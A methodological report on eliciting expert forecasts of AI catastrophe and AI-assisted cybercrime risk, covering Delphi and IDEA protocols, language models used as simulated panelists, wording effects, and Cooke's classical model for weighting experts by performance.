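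The 18 risks reached a 10% chance of catastrophe in a business-as-usual scenario, in which companies and governments take no additional steps against AI risks. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. In a second scenario, with "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, both figures fell to 12%, and five risks stayed above 10%. The organisers deliberately did not specify the precautions, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

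These figures also depend on a broad definition of catastrophe. More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would qualify, but so would a total surveillance state or power cuts across several countries. The organisers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after six people tried out the questionnaire while thinking aloud, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. But the level below catastrophic still ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. The experts never estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe, and adding up their estimates for the 18 risks wouldn't give it, because one disaster could count under several headings.

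The organisers chose specialists because they thought generalists could not tell 24 technical risks apart. They accept that specialists may be less well calibrated than forecasters with a track record. Participants rated only risks in their own areas, which probably worry them more than they worry other people. The paper compares its results with those of forecasting tournaments, whose participants put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but those tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths or more.

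The study can't show whether insiders and academics disagree. Its supplement lists the employers of 227 participants, of whom 102 worked at universities and only nine at frontier AI companies. It does not break the forecasts down by employer, and although the organisers have put their data online, even a complete breakdown would show little. About 44% of the panel rated the risk from dangerous capabilities, so perhaps four of the nine insiders did. Judging by the uncertainty in the published average, the answers varied so much that an average of four people would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. An organiser who wants to compare the groups has to recruit many more insiders before the first round.

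### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol keeps Delphi's private forecasts but lets panelists talk to each other. They investigate the question and forecast alone, discuss the anonymous results with a facilitator, and then make a second private estimate. The organiser aggregates the answers mathematically. Victoria Hemming and colleagues published the standard guide to the protocol in 2018. The facilitator uses the discussion to clear up ambiguous words, share evidence and test arguments, without pushing for consensus. Panelists who still disagree enter different numbers. Any remaining disagreement shows readers how uncertain the answer is, and forcing the panel to agree would hide it.

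For quantities, the protocol uses a four-part question. Panelists give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and their best guess, and then say how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. This is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people asked directly for a range that they are 80% sure of usually give one that is much too narrow. In 2010 Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-part question on epidemiologists and ecologists. After they adjusted all the ranges to 80% confidence, 68% contained the true value. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than in earlier studies that used other formats.

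The adjustment is necessary because panelists choose different levels of confidence. If *L*, *B* and *U* are the lowest value, best guess and highest value, *C* is the stated confidence and *S* is the standard level, the new limits are

*B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C* and *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*.

Suppose a panelist expects $50 billion of cybercrime losses and is 60% confident that the losses will fall between $20 billion and $120 billion. At 80% confidence, the limits become $10 billion and $143 billion.

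The method suits quantities better than the chance of a single event. We can eventually check whether losses fell between $10 billion and $143 billion, but not whether the "true" chance of an AI catastrophe lay between 2% and 20%, because it will either happen or not. The guide therefore leaves out the confidence rating for questions about an event's probability. The formula can also give impossible results for rare events. A best guess of 1% with a lower limit of 0.1% and 50% confidence would produce a new lower limit of −0.44%.

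Hemming and colleagues also tested the protocol on 14 future events at Australia's Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and scored their forecasts once the outcomes were known. Discussion improved both individual and group forecasts, and the group averages almost always beat the individuals. This is better evidence than most Delphi experiments offer because the questions were about the future. However, the outcomes were known soon afterwards, and nobody had to imagine an unprecedented event.

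### Two panels on AI and cybercrime

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used the IDEA protocol to estimate how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at one step of a cyberattack, making and deploying malware, with the help of a language model. Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%. The experts saw five hacking puzzles from a test called Cybench, which the fastest human teams had needed between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve. For each puzzle, they estimated the chance of success assuming it was the hardest the model could reliably solve. They had 7.5 minutes to read and estimate, 5 to discuss and 2.5 to revise.

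The experts worked in two groups, with people from the same organisation in different groups. On the second-hardest puzzle, the three people in the first group who answered moved from an average of 52% to 58% after discussion, and the gap between their highest and lowest answers shrank from 20 percentage points to 5. The two in the other group started at 35% and 32% and both ended at 33%. Discussion brought the answers within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 points to 25.

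Each group had settled on its own reason. The first thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The second thought that tidy puzzles are a poor guide to real malware work, which involves many connected problems. An organiser with only one group would have reported either 58% or 33%, with near-unanimous support. Running at least two separate groups is an easy way to find out how much of the agreement comes from the conversation.

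The figures for the three hardest puzzles come from only five people. Of the twenty experts invited, eleven accepted and nine took part, but two left halfway through and the organisers excluded two more who had misread the question. Others may also have misunderstood parts of it. Participants asked how well defended the target was, how long the criminals had and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or just once, and Murray and colleagues noticed that the experts were answering under slightly different assumptions.

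A larger study from the same group at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, gave the experts more time. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. The experts considered a ransomware attack on a small company and estimated, for models at five levels of ability, quantities such as the number of attackers, their chance of succeeding at each step and the damage. They answered the four-part question on their own time, attended an online workshop run by superforecasters, and then answered again. One scenario could require 50 sets of estimates per person in each round.

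In this arrangement, the specialists supply the numbers and the superforecasters question the reasons behind them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, also recommend short calibration exercises for specialists who are not used to probabilities. To test whether an expert reviewer was paying attention, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent for review, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. An organiser could easily copy this check, although one attentive reviewer doesn't show that others would do as well.

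The nine experts differed much more on the number of attackers and the size of the damage than on the probability of success. One expert apparently ignored the figure for a world without AI and gave an answer a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. A low correlation may indicate overconfidence, but an insider with good private information would be right to give a narrow range far from everyone else's.

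### Language models as panelists

Finding nine specialists for weeks of work is hard, so the same study also tried five simulated experts, each of them Claude Sonnet 4.5 given a different description of a career in cybersecurity. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Once all the factors were combined, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated panel's. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, and they sometimes estimated that a more capable model would help criminals less than a weaker one, even though under the instructions it could do everything the weaker one could.

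Lorenz and Fritz simulated a Delphi process, using language models as both the experts and the mediator who summarises the answers between rounds. They first asked the simulated experts questions with known answers, such as how often an AI agent succeeds on a set of hacking tasks, given the results of other agents. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 percentage points on average. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and tests, the predictions became much worse, which suggests that the models relied on prior information about the agents.

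The researchers then repeated the malware exercise. The two human groups had differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's panel was only 5 points away from the more worried human group, while Claude's was nearly 13 points above that group. Nobody knows the true figure, and the less worried group may have been closer to it, so these results don't show that GPT-5.1 was right.

A simulated panel also has much less variety than it appears to. In the ransomware exercise, estimates from different characters played by the same model initially differed by 2.4 points, and by only 0.5 points after the mediator's feedback. Estimates from the same character played by different models still differed by 4.4 points. Replacing the security specialists with five identical "superforecasters" in the malware exercise changed the estimates by 3 points or less. One can't learn how insiders and superforecasters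 differ by asking one model to play both, and a model playing an insider doesn't have the company's confidential data.

Simulated panels are more useful for finding faults in a questionnaire. On the ransomware question, both models gave surprisingly low figures for the damage. The briefing put the share of victims who pay at 30% and the amount they pay at $550,000. The question concerned only victims who pay, but the models' written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz specified which amount they wanted, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. An organiser can run such a test in an afternoon, before taking up any expert's time.

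### Wording

Human experts are just as sensitive to wording. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace's team assigned the questions at random, so a difference in who answered can't explain the 69-year gap.

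The form of the answer matters too. In these surveys, people who named the year by which the chance would reach 50% expected AI to advance sooner than people who gave the chance for a fixed year. The survey's questions about extinction also drew contradictory answers. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 10% for the same outcome caused specifically by humans failing to control AI, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it.

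The XPT's organisers found an even larger effect in a separate survey of college graduates. When they asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median estimate of extinction from AI fell from a few percent to less than one in a million. By comparison, the XPT's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of about ten. Trained forecasters may be less easily swayed than the public, but an organiser who asks one group for percentages and another for odds can't tell whether a difference between them comes from the people or the format.

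Organisers can also misreport an answer to a clear question. The LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. No official statistic will show which one has come true, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert's prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected in November 2025, and the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose that scenario.

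The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario can differ widely from the probability the expert gives that scenario. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 17% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 17%, or about 23%. Another expert gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects shares of 70% and 3%. This expert would also answer about 23%, despite thinking rapid progress three times as likely. Panelists would also be choosing the best match of three scenarios, so a vote for one would not mean that everything in its description had happened.

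Differences between groups of experts can be small by comparison. In LEAP's early rounds, only 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were statistically significant, not many more than chance would produce. An organiser should therefore test the wording before deciding how to weight the groups. One way is to write two versions of the target question that ought to have the same answer, and give each to a random half of the insiders and a random half of the outsiders. If the gap between the versions is larger than the gap between the groups, rewriting the question will improve the forecast more than adjusting the weights.

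## Scoring forecasters with Cooke's classical model

Panelists differ widely in skill and are poor judges of which colleagues have it. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of one another matched years of experience and publication records but not accuracy. In 1988 Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, and two colleagues proposed testing the experts instead. Their method, the classical model, is named after classical statistics, and researchers have since applied it to volcanoes, nuclear accidents and melting ice sheets.

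The organiser first writes seed questions, which ask for quantities in the panel's field that the panelists don't know but the organiser knows or will soon know. Panelists give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each seed question and each target question. Once the true values for the seed questions are known, the organiser gives each panelist a calibration score and an information score and multiplies the two to get a weight. The panel's forecast for a target question is the weighted average of the panelists' distributions, called a linear pool.

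Panelists accept this rule before they see its result. In an interview, *Building on Foundations* (2021), Cooke said that panelists needn't adopt the combined forecast as their own opinion, but that anyone who rejects it has to show how the procedure was inconsistent with its principles or how to improve those principles.

### The calibration score

The three quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If a forecaster is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest quantile, 45% between the lowest and the middle one, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. These expected shares are *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The organiser counts where the true values of the *N* seeds actually fell, which gives the observed shares *s*, and measures the mismatch with the relative information

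*I*(*s*; *p*) = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*).

The sum runs over the four intervals, and an empty interval adds nothing. The result is zero if the observed shares equal the expected ones, and it grows as they differ more. The organiser multiplies it by 2*N*, because the same mismatch is stronger evidence of poor calibration over 50 questions than over 10. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2*N* · *I*(*s*; *p*).

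The chi-square distribution approximates how large the mismatch gets by chance alone. It has 3 degrees of freedom because the four shares add up to one, so any three determine the fourth. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a mismatch at least this large. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, each answer ten seed questions.

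| Where the true value fell | Expected share | A's share | A's *s* ln(*s*/*p*) | B's share | B's *s* ln(*s*/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.4 | 0.832 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.047 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.1 | −0.150 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.538 |
| *I*(*s*; *p*) | | | 0.075 | | 1.057 |
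| 2*N* · *I*(*s*; *p*) | | | 1.5 | | 21.1 |
| Calibration score | | | 0.68 | | 0.0001 |

A's 90% ranges missed one true value in ten, as they should. B's missed seven in ten, and a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly about once in 10,000 tries.

Only large differences in score, like this one, are meaningful. Ten true values can't split into shares of exactly 5% and 45%, so the best possible score with ten seeds is 0.83. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, compare two forecasters who gave identical ranges on ten questions and differed only in four of their middle values. The forecaster who got those four exactly right scored 0.39, while the other scored 0.83. The exact hits counted as falling in the lower of the two middle intervals, so that interval held too many of the true values. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05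 as good and ignoring finer distinctions.

Most experts don't reach even that level. In the 33 studies Colson and Cooke examined, only 87 of the 322 experts scored above 0.05. About a third scored below 0.0001, like forecaster B, although all of them were established in their fields.

### Information, weights and the cut-off

Because calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative, the model also measures how concentrated they are. For each question, the organiser finds the smallest interval that contains every panelist's quantiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at both ends. If *r* is the share of this whole range that each of a forecaster's four intervals takes up, the information score is

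Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*),

averaged over the seed questions. Suppose the question asks for a percentage and the range is 0 to 100. Quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 divide the range into shares of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 and score 1.15. Quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55.

The information score depends on the positions of all three quantiles, not only on the distance between the outer two. Hanea and Nane show that quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also get a score of about 1.15, because they put a 45% chance on an interval just two points wide. The score also depends on the other panelists' answers, which help to set the range, so information scores from different studies aren't exactly comparable.

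A forecaster's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score,

unless the calibration score is below a cut-off, in which case the weight is zero. Calibration dominates the product because it varies far more. Within a typical study, information scores differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by factors of thousands or millions. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, which Colson and Cooke describe, the calibration scores of nine experts ran from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. If forecaster A has an information score of 0.55 and forecaster B has three times as much, B still gets less than 0.05% of the weight.

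Calibration deliberately counts for more than information. The information score does not depend on how close a forecast came to the truth, so anyone can raise it by giving narrower ranges. If the two scores counted equally, overconfidence would increase a forecaster's weight.

The software sets the cut-off by trying each panelist's calibration score, pooling the forecasters who pass, and scoring each pool on the seeds as if it were another panelist. It keeps the cut-off that gives the pool the highest product of calibration and information. Often very few forecasters pass. In the Great Lakes study, seven of the nine experts got zero weight, and in 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, one expert got all the weight. An organiser who has balanced insiders and outsiders could therefore end up with a single person's forecast.

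Experts with zero weight still affect the result a little, because their quantiles help set the range for every question. In an ice-sheet study that Hanea and Nane use as an example, removing one such expert altogether lowered the combined forecast's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

A variant of the model gives each forecaster a different weight on each question, using the information score for that question instead of the average. An insider who gives narrow ranges on questions about AI models and wide ones on questions about legislation would then count for less on legislation. This only works if forecasters know the limits of their knowledge. Cooke's *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (2016), which accompanies a 2017 paper with Colson, mentions anecdotal evidence that the variant works better as experts get more training in probability.

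### How far the score rewards honesty

The Brier score rewards honesty on every question. Cooke proves a weaker result for the classical model, that honesty gives the best expected score in the long run, provided there is a cut-off. If a forecaster always reports ranges narrower than their actual beliefs, then with enough seeds the observed shares will settle at values different from the expected ones, and the calibration score will fall towards zero. An honest, well-calibrated forecaster's score averages around 0.5, however many seeds there are.

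The proof covers forecasters who see the seeds as independent and apply the same probabilities to each. It doesn't rule out planning the shares. Suppose the answers to ten seed questions are percentages, and a forecaster is sure only that all the true values lie between 5 and 95. The forecaster gives quantiles of 1, 2 and 3 for one question, so that the truth falls above the top quantile, and 97, 98 and 99 for another, so that it falls below the bottom one. The forecaster gives 1, 98 and 99 for four of the remaining questions and 1, 2 and 99 for the other four. The shares are then certain to be 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. None of these answers is honest, but they earn a calibration score of 0.83, the best possible, and an information score of about 1.9 if each question's range is 0 to 100.

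Anyone who reads these answers will notice that they are absurd, but a cautious cheat could do the same thing less obviously. Some members of an AI panel may badly want the combined figure to be high or low, so the organiser should ask for short written reasons on both the seed and target questions and read the answers before calculating any weights.

### From quantities to rare events

The classical model was built for continuous quantities such as costs, temperatures and numbers of fish. AI risk forecasts are usually single probabilities that a rare event will happen, so an organiser can't put them into the formulas above.

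Cooke proposed a version of the model for probabilities. Forecasters sort events into probability bins, such as 0% to 10%, and the organiser compares the share of events in each bin that happen with the bin's midpoint. Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, found only a couple of real applications, probably because this version needs so many questions. They quote a rule of thumb that each bin needs enough questions for the expected number of events that happen and the expected number that don't to both be at least four. The lowest of ten bins has a midpoint of 5%, so it needs 80 questions, and all ten bins together need at least 288. Checking forecasts of 1% would take 400 questions about events that rare.

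Hanea and Nane tried to reduce the number of seed questions needed by using a different formula, which they tested on forecasts of world events from the IARPA tournament. The results were unstable. One participant who had answered 66 questions scored 0.63 under the standard formula, 0.82 under a variant based on simulation and 0.1 under the new formula. Few AI panelists would answer even 66 seed questions.

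Asking about a quantity, such as the number of people AI will kill by 2100, doesn't solve the problem either. Each forecaster would give three quantiles, and a catastrophe with a chance below 5% lies beyond the highest of them. Two people who put extinction at 3% and 0.3%, like the XPT's two groups, could therefore give identical quantiles. The pooled forecast would also give extinction a probability of zero, because the model's range ends just past the highest answer. If the panel's quantiles run from 1 death to 1 million, the range ends at about 1.1 million deaths, or at about 4 million if the organiser uses a logarithmic scale.

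Counts close to zero cause a similar problem. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert who expects one of ten coral reefs to become diseased. The only lower number the expert can give for the 5% quantile is zero, which implies a 5% chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. A question about how many AI models governments will ban next year would have the same problem.

An organiser could also calculate weights from seed questions about quantities and apply them to the panelists' probabilities. This assumes that people who estimate quantities well also estimate probabilities well. Hanea and Nane advise using exactly the same format for seed and target questions, and they cite two studies in which experts who judged single quantities well tended to judge the relationships between quantities badly.

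It is safer to use the model only for the quantities in an AI risk estimate. In a study like SaferAI's on ransomware, an organiser could weight the experts by performance for the number of attackers and the damage per attack, weight them equally for the probabilities, and say so in the report.

### How many seeds to ask

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds. Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15 when the panel has up to 35 target questions and at least a day to answer them, though they admit that this is based on experience, not research on fatigue. With ten seeds the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation, and in *Building on Foundations* Cooke says that removing a single seed can change an expert's score by a factor of two or three. Twenty is convenient because it is the smallest number at which the observed shares can match the expected ones exactly. At five minutes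 each, 20 seeds take an hour and 40 minutes, which leaves time for targets within the four-hour limit that *Building on Foundations* gives for an individual session.

All panelists should answer the same seeds. If forecaster A had the same shares over 20 questions instead of 10, the calibration score would drop from 0.68 to 0.39, because the same mismatch over more questions is stronger evidence of poor calibration. An insider who skips half the seeds for confidentiality reasons would therefore have an unfair advantage over a superforecaster who answers them all. The organiser can correct for this by using the smaller number of answered seeds as *N* for both.

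Extra seed questions add little information if their answers have a common cause. Suppose all ten are about the best year-end AI scores on various benchmarks, and progress turns out faster than a forecaster expected. Seven true values fall between the forecaster's 50% and 95% quantiles, and three fall above the 95% quantile. The forecaster's calibration score is 0.0007, although underestimating the pace of progress may have been their only mistake.

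*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) works out how much such overlap matters and corrects for it by replacing *N* in the formula with the number of independent seeds that would carry the same information. If the ten benchmark questions are worth five independent ones, the forecaster's score rises from 0.0007 to 0.04. If the surprises on every pair of seeds have a correlation of at least 0.25, the seeds are worth at most about 15 independent ones, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about 7. In a real study of political violence, Calleo estimated that 21 seeds were worth about 11 independent ones, though the estimate ranged from 8 to 15 depending on the assumptions.

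The overlap is also unfair to generalists. Calleo simulated panels that answered 20 strongly related seeds. The usual score fell below 0.05 for about a quarter of the well-calibrated generalists, instead of the expected twentieth. Well-informed experts were affected less, because they already knew part of what surprised the others. On an AI panel with mostly benchmark seeds, this would move weight from superforecasters to insiders even if both groups were equally well calibrated. The correction reduces the unfairness, but it didn't make the combined forecasts more accurate in Calleo's simulations.

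Calleo recommends recording what each seed measures and which region and period it covers, so analysts can estimate the overlap later. For AI seeds, recording the company and the type of task would also make sense.

### What makes a seed relevant

Seed questions have to come from the panel's own field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution clearly outscored its students on technical questions. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than anyone else on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and that their answers to these questions don't predict how well they will do in their own field.

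The best seeds cover the same subject as the target and ask about something that hasn't been published yet. The Great Lakes study had 13 such seeds, on figures such as the weight of fish landed commercially in 2006, which government agencies released after the experts had answered. The targets were the same figures for 2025, and what they would have been if ships had never brought in foreign species. If no such data are due, organisers can use unpublished past results or questions about a neighbouring subject. Questions about past results in a neighbouring subject are a last resort.

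Relevance is harder to judge for an AI catastrophe because the target spans several subjects. Hanea and Nane advise using a balanced selection of seed questions from each discipline, or separate panels. Balance matters because the choice of seeds can determine who gets the most weight. Fifteen questions about model capabilities will tend to favour insiders, while fifteen about elections and legislation will tend to favour superforecasters. The organiser should therefore divide the target into its main parts, write a few seeds for each, and publish the list of topics before anyone answers. No choice of topics can show whether performance on the seeds predicts accuracy about a catastrophe decades away.

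Seed questions should also require judgement, not just memory. One or two specialists who won't be on the panel should try the questions first. Briefing papers mustn't contain the answers. If the answers already exist, panelists should respond in a live session with the organiser so that they can't look them up.

### When an insider already knows the answer

A seed question tests how well people handle uncertainty, so it doesn't work on a panelist who already knows the answer. Panelists seldom know the answers to questions about fish landings in advance, but employees of an AI company may see a benchmark result weeks before the public does. Suppose an insider is overconfident, and five of ten true values fall outside their ranges, two below and three above. Their calibration score is 0.014. If the insider had already seen the results for three of those five questions and set ranges that included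 them, only two values would fall outside, one at each end, and the score would be about 0.7. The insider's weight would rise fifty-fold, and by even more if they also gave narrow ranges around the known results, but their judgement about everything they hadn't seen would be as poor as before.

If an insider forecasts next year's results well because of a good general sense of how fast models are improving, that skill may also help with the target question. The organiser therefore needs to exclude only questions whose answers somebody has already seen. Confidentiality is another reason to exclude those questions, because an insider who gives a very narrow range for an unreleased model's result may be giving away a secret, and one who widens the range to protect it will get a misleading score.

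An organiser with a panel meeting in January 2027 could use these three seeds:

1. What total losses, in US dollars, will the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center report for complaints received in 2026?
2. In March 2027 an independent evaluator will write 200 new office tasks and give them, one attempt each, to the public AI agent that leads a named ranking on 1 March. What percentage will the agent complete?
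3. How many bills on artificial intelligence will American states enact between 1 January and 30 June 2027, according to the list that the National Conference of State Legislatures shows on 1 September?

The question on crime losses suits a panel that is also forecasting future cybercrime, as in the LEAP question about 2031. By January the year is over but the total is unpublished, as with the fish landings, and AI companies have no early access to it. The office tasks measure capability, but no insider can have seen the result because the tasks don't exist yet. Insiders may know that a better agent is due before March, but this advantage is fair and they still can't be certain of the result. The state laws are relevant because the XPT's groups disagreed about whether regulation would intervene. The three answers also have largely separate causes, so a surprise in one needn't mean surprises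 in the others. However, the organiser can't calculate the weights until September.

This seed looks similar but is a bad one:

- What percentage will OpenAI report for its next model on a named coding benchmark?

OpenAI's employees may already know the answer, and some of them can influence it. The company decides how many attempts the model gets, which settings to use and whether to publish the result. If it publishes nothing, the seed question never resolves. A panelist from a rival company doesn't have the same information, so even two insiders wouldn't be scored on equal terms.

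Since an organiser can't foresee every leak, each seed should include a box for experts to tick if they have seen the answer or helped to produce it. If anyone ticks it, the organiser should drop that seed for the whole panel, so that everyone is still scored on the same questions. The organiser should therefore write a few more seeds than the scoring needs.

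## Testing performance weights against equal weights in other fields

A plain average is easy to calculate, so performance weights are worth using only if they produce better forecasts. Most of the evidence comes from Cooke and other users of the classical model. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, reviewed 45 panels that clients had commissioned. For each panel, they compared the performance-weighted forecast, the equally weighted forecast and the best single expert's forecast by multiplying each one's calibration and information scores.

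The performance-weighted forecast beat both the equal-weighted forecast and the best expert's on 27 panels. On another 15, it was identical to the best expert's because one person had received all the weight. The best expert beat both combinations on two panels, and equal weights came first on one, which dealt with ammonia.

The answers to a panel's target questions usually stay unknown, but for one of the 45 panels they became known within a year. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts forecast office rents in Dutch cities, which were the seeds, and the rents of buildings that an investment firm managed, which were the targets. Over all 31 questions, the performance-weighted forecast had a calibration score of 0.82 and the equally weighted one had 0.005. On the seeds, all three managers scored higher than both analysts, and one manager received all the weight. The equally weighted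 medians were slightly closer to the true rents, but the equally weighted forecast scored badly because its medians were usually too high. The true rent was above the median for only four of the 16 seeds.

### Training sets and test sets

Cooke and Goossens scored each forecast on the same seeds that had determined the weights, which gives performance weights an unfair advantage. Suppose ten people each guess the results of ten coin tosses. The best of them will probably get at least seven right. Giving that person all the weight would score well on those ten tosses, but it wouldn't help predict the next ten.

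Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, raised this objection in 2008. He left out one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the others, and scored the weighted forecast on the missing question. Performance weights did better than equal weights on nine of the 14 panels he examined, which could easily be luck.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, repeat Cooke's reply that Clemen's test is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%, and a coin lands heads five times and tails five times. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails and predicts it from the other tosses, the first expert gets four times as much weight as the second, and the combined chance of tails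 falls to 32%. Leaving out a head lowers the combined chance of heads to 32% in the same way, so the weighted forecast does worse than 50% on every toss. Clemen's test does have this bias, although the example uses a simpler weighting rule than the classical model.

Leaving out a single seed has another drawback, because one question gives almost no information about calibration. Colson and Cooke instead divided each panel's seeds into a training set, which they used to set the weights, and a test set, on which they scored the forecasts. They put about 80% of the seeds in the training set. For a panel with ten seeds, that leaves two for testing, and they averaged the scores over all 45 ways to choose those two.

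They did this for 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds. When they scored the forecasts on the same seeds that had set the weights, performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 32 studies, and their combined score was typically 3.4 times as high. On the test sets, performance weights scored higher in 26 studies, and the typical ratio fell to 1.44. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights scoring higher in 26 or more studies would be about one in a thousand. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) later extended the test to 49 studies. Performance weights scored higher in 42 of them, with a typical ratio of 1.63.

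Scores on a panel's own seed questions can be misleading. For a panel on surgical procedures, the performance-weighted forecast scored 0.61 on those questions and the equally weighted forecast scored 0.36. On the test sets, the performance-weighted forecast scored less than half as much as the equally weighted one.

Other researchers' tests had given mixed results. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 older studies, but no significant difference when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's figures don't match those from the standard software. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45. After removing overlapping studies, Colson and Cooke combined these results with their own and found that performance weights did better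 in 54 of 73 studies.

Performance-weighted forecasts won because they were narrower, which gave them higher information scores. In the 49 studies, their average calibration score on the test sets was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5, so the loss of calibration was small. Cooke and colleagues consider this a good trade, since doubling the information score corresponds to roughly halving the width of a 90% range.

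However, a test set of two questions is bad at detecting overconfidence. If a forecaster's 90% ranges miss five of ten true values, the calibration score is at most 0.014. If they miss one of two, it is 0.19, which looks acceptable. Small test sets also make calibration scores more alike without changing the difference in information, which probably helps the method with narrower ranges, although Colson and Cooke argue that both methods are affected equally. When Colson and Cooke held back half of the seeds for testing, performance weights did better in 22 of the 33 studies and the typical ratio fell to 1.28. That drop may also reflect poorer weights, since the training sets were smaller. The advantage of performance weights is therefore probably real, but much smaller than the original comparison suggested.

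### Point forecasts

Some clients want a single best figure instead of a range. The working paper *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) compared several ways to produce one from the same 49 studies, using the equally weighted average of the experts' medians as the baseline. The published version revised some of the results.

| Method compared with the baseline | Improvement, 2019 version | Improvement, published version |
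|---|---|---|
| Performance-weighted average of the medians | 43% | not given |
| Median of the equally weighted linear pool | 29% | 46% |
| Median of the performance-weighted linear pool | 58% | 65% |

An improvement of 65% here means that the baseline's typical error was 1.65 times the better method's, so the better method reduced the error by 39%. Converted the same way, the working paper's improvements of 43% and 29% are error reductions of 30% and 22%.

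Much of the benefit also comes from pooling the experts' whole distributions rather than from weighting them by performance. According to the published figures, pooling with equal weights and then taking the median reduces the baseline's error by 32%. Adding performance weights reduces the remaining error by only about 12%.

In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the equal-weight and performance-weight pools were both close to 200. A few very high answers can pull up an average of medians, but they have little effect on the median of a pooled distribution. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that extreme errors are so common among experts that averages of their point forecasts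 may not stabilize as more experts are added.

The percentages in the table come from the same seeds that set the weights. This matters less than it did for the combined scores, because the classical model doesn't base weights on how close experts' medians are to the truth. Eggstaff's team found that the performance-weighted median was also closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of predictions about held-back seeds.

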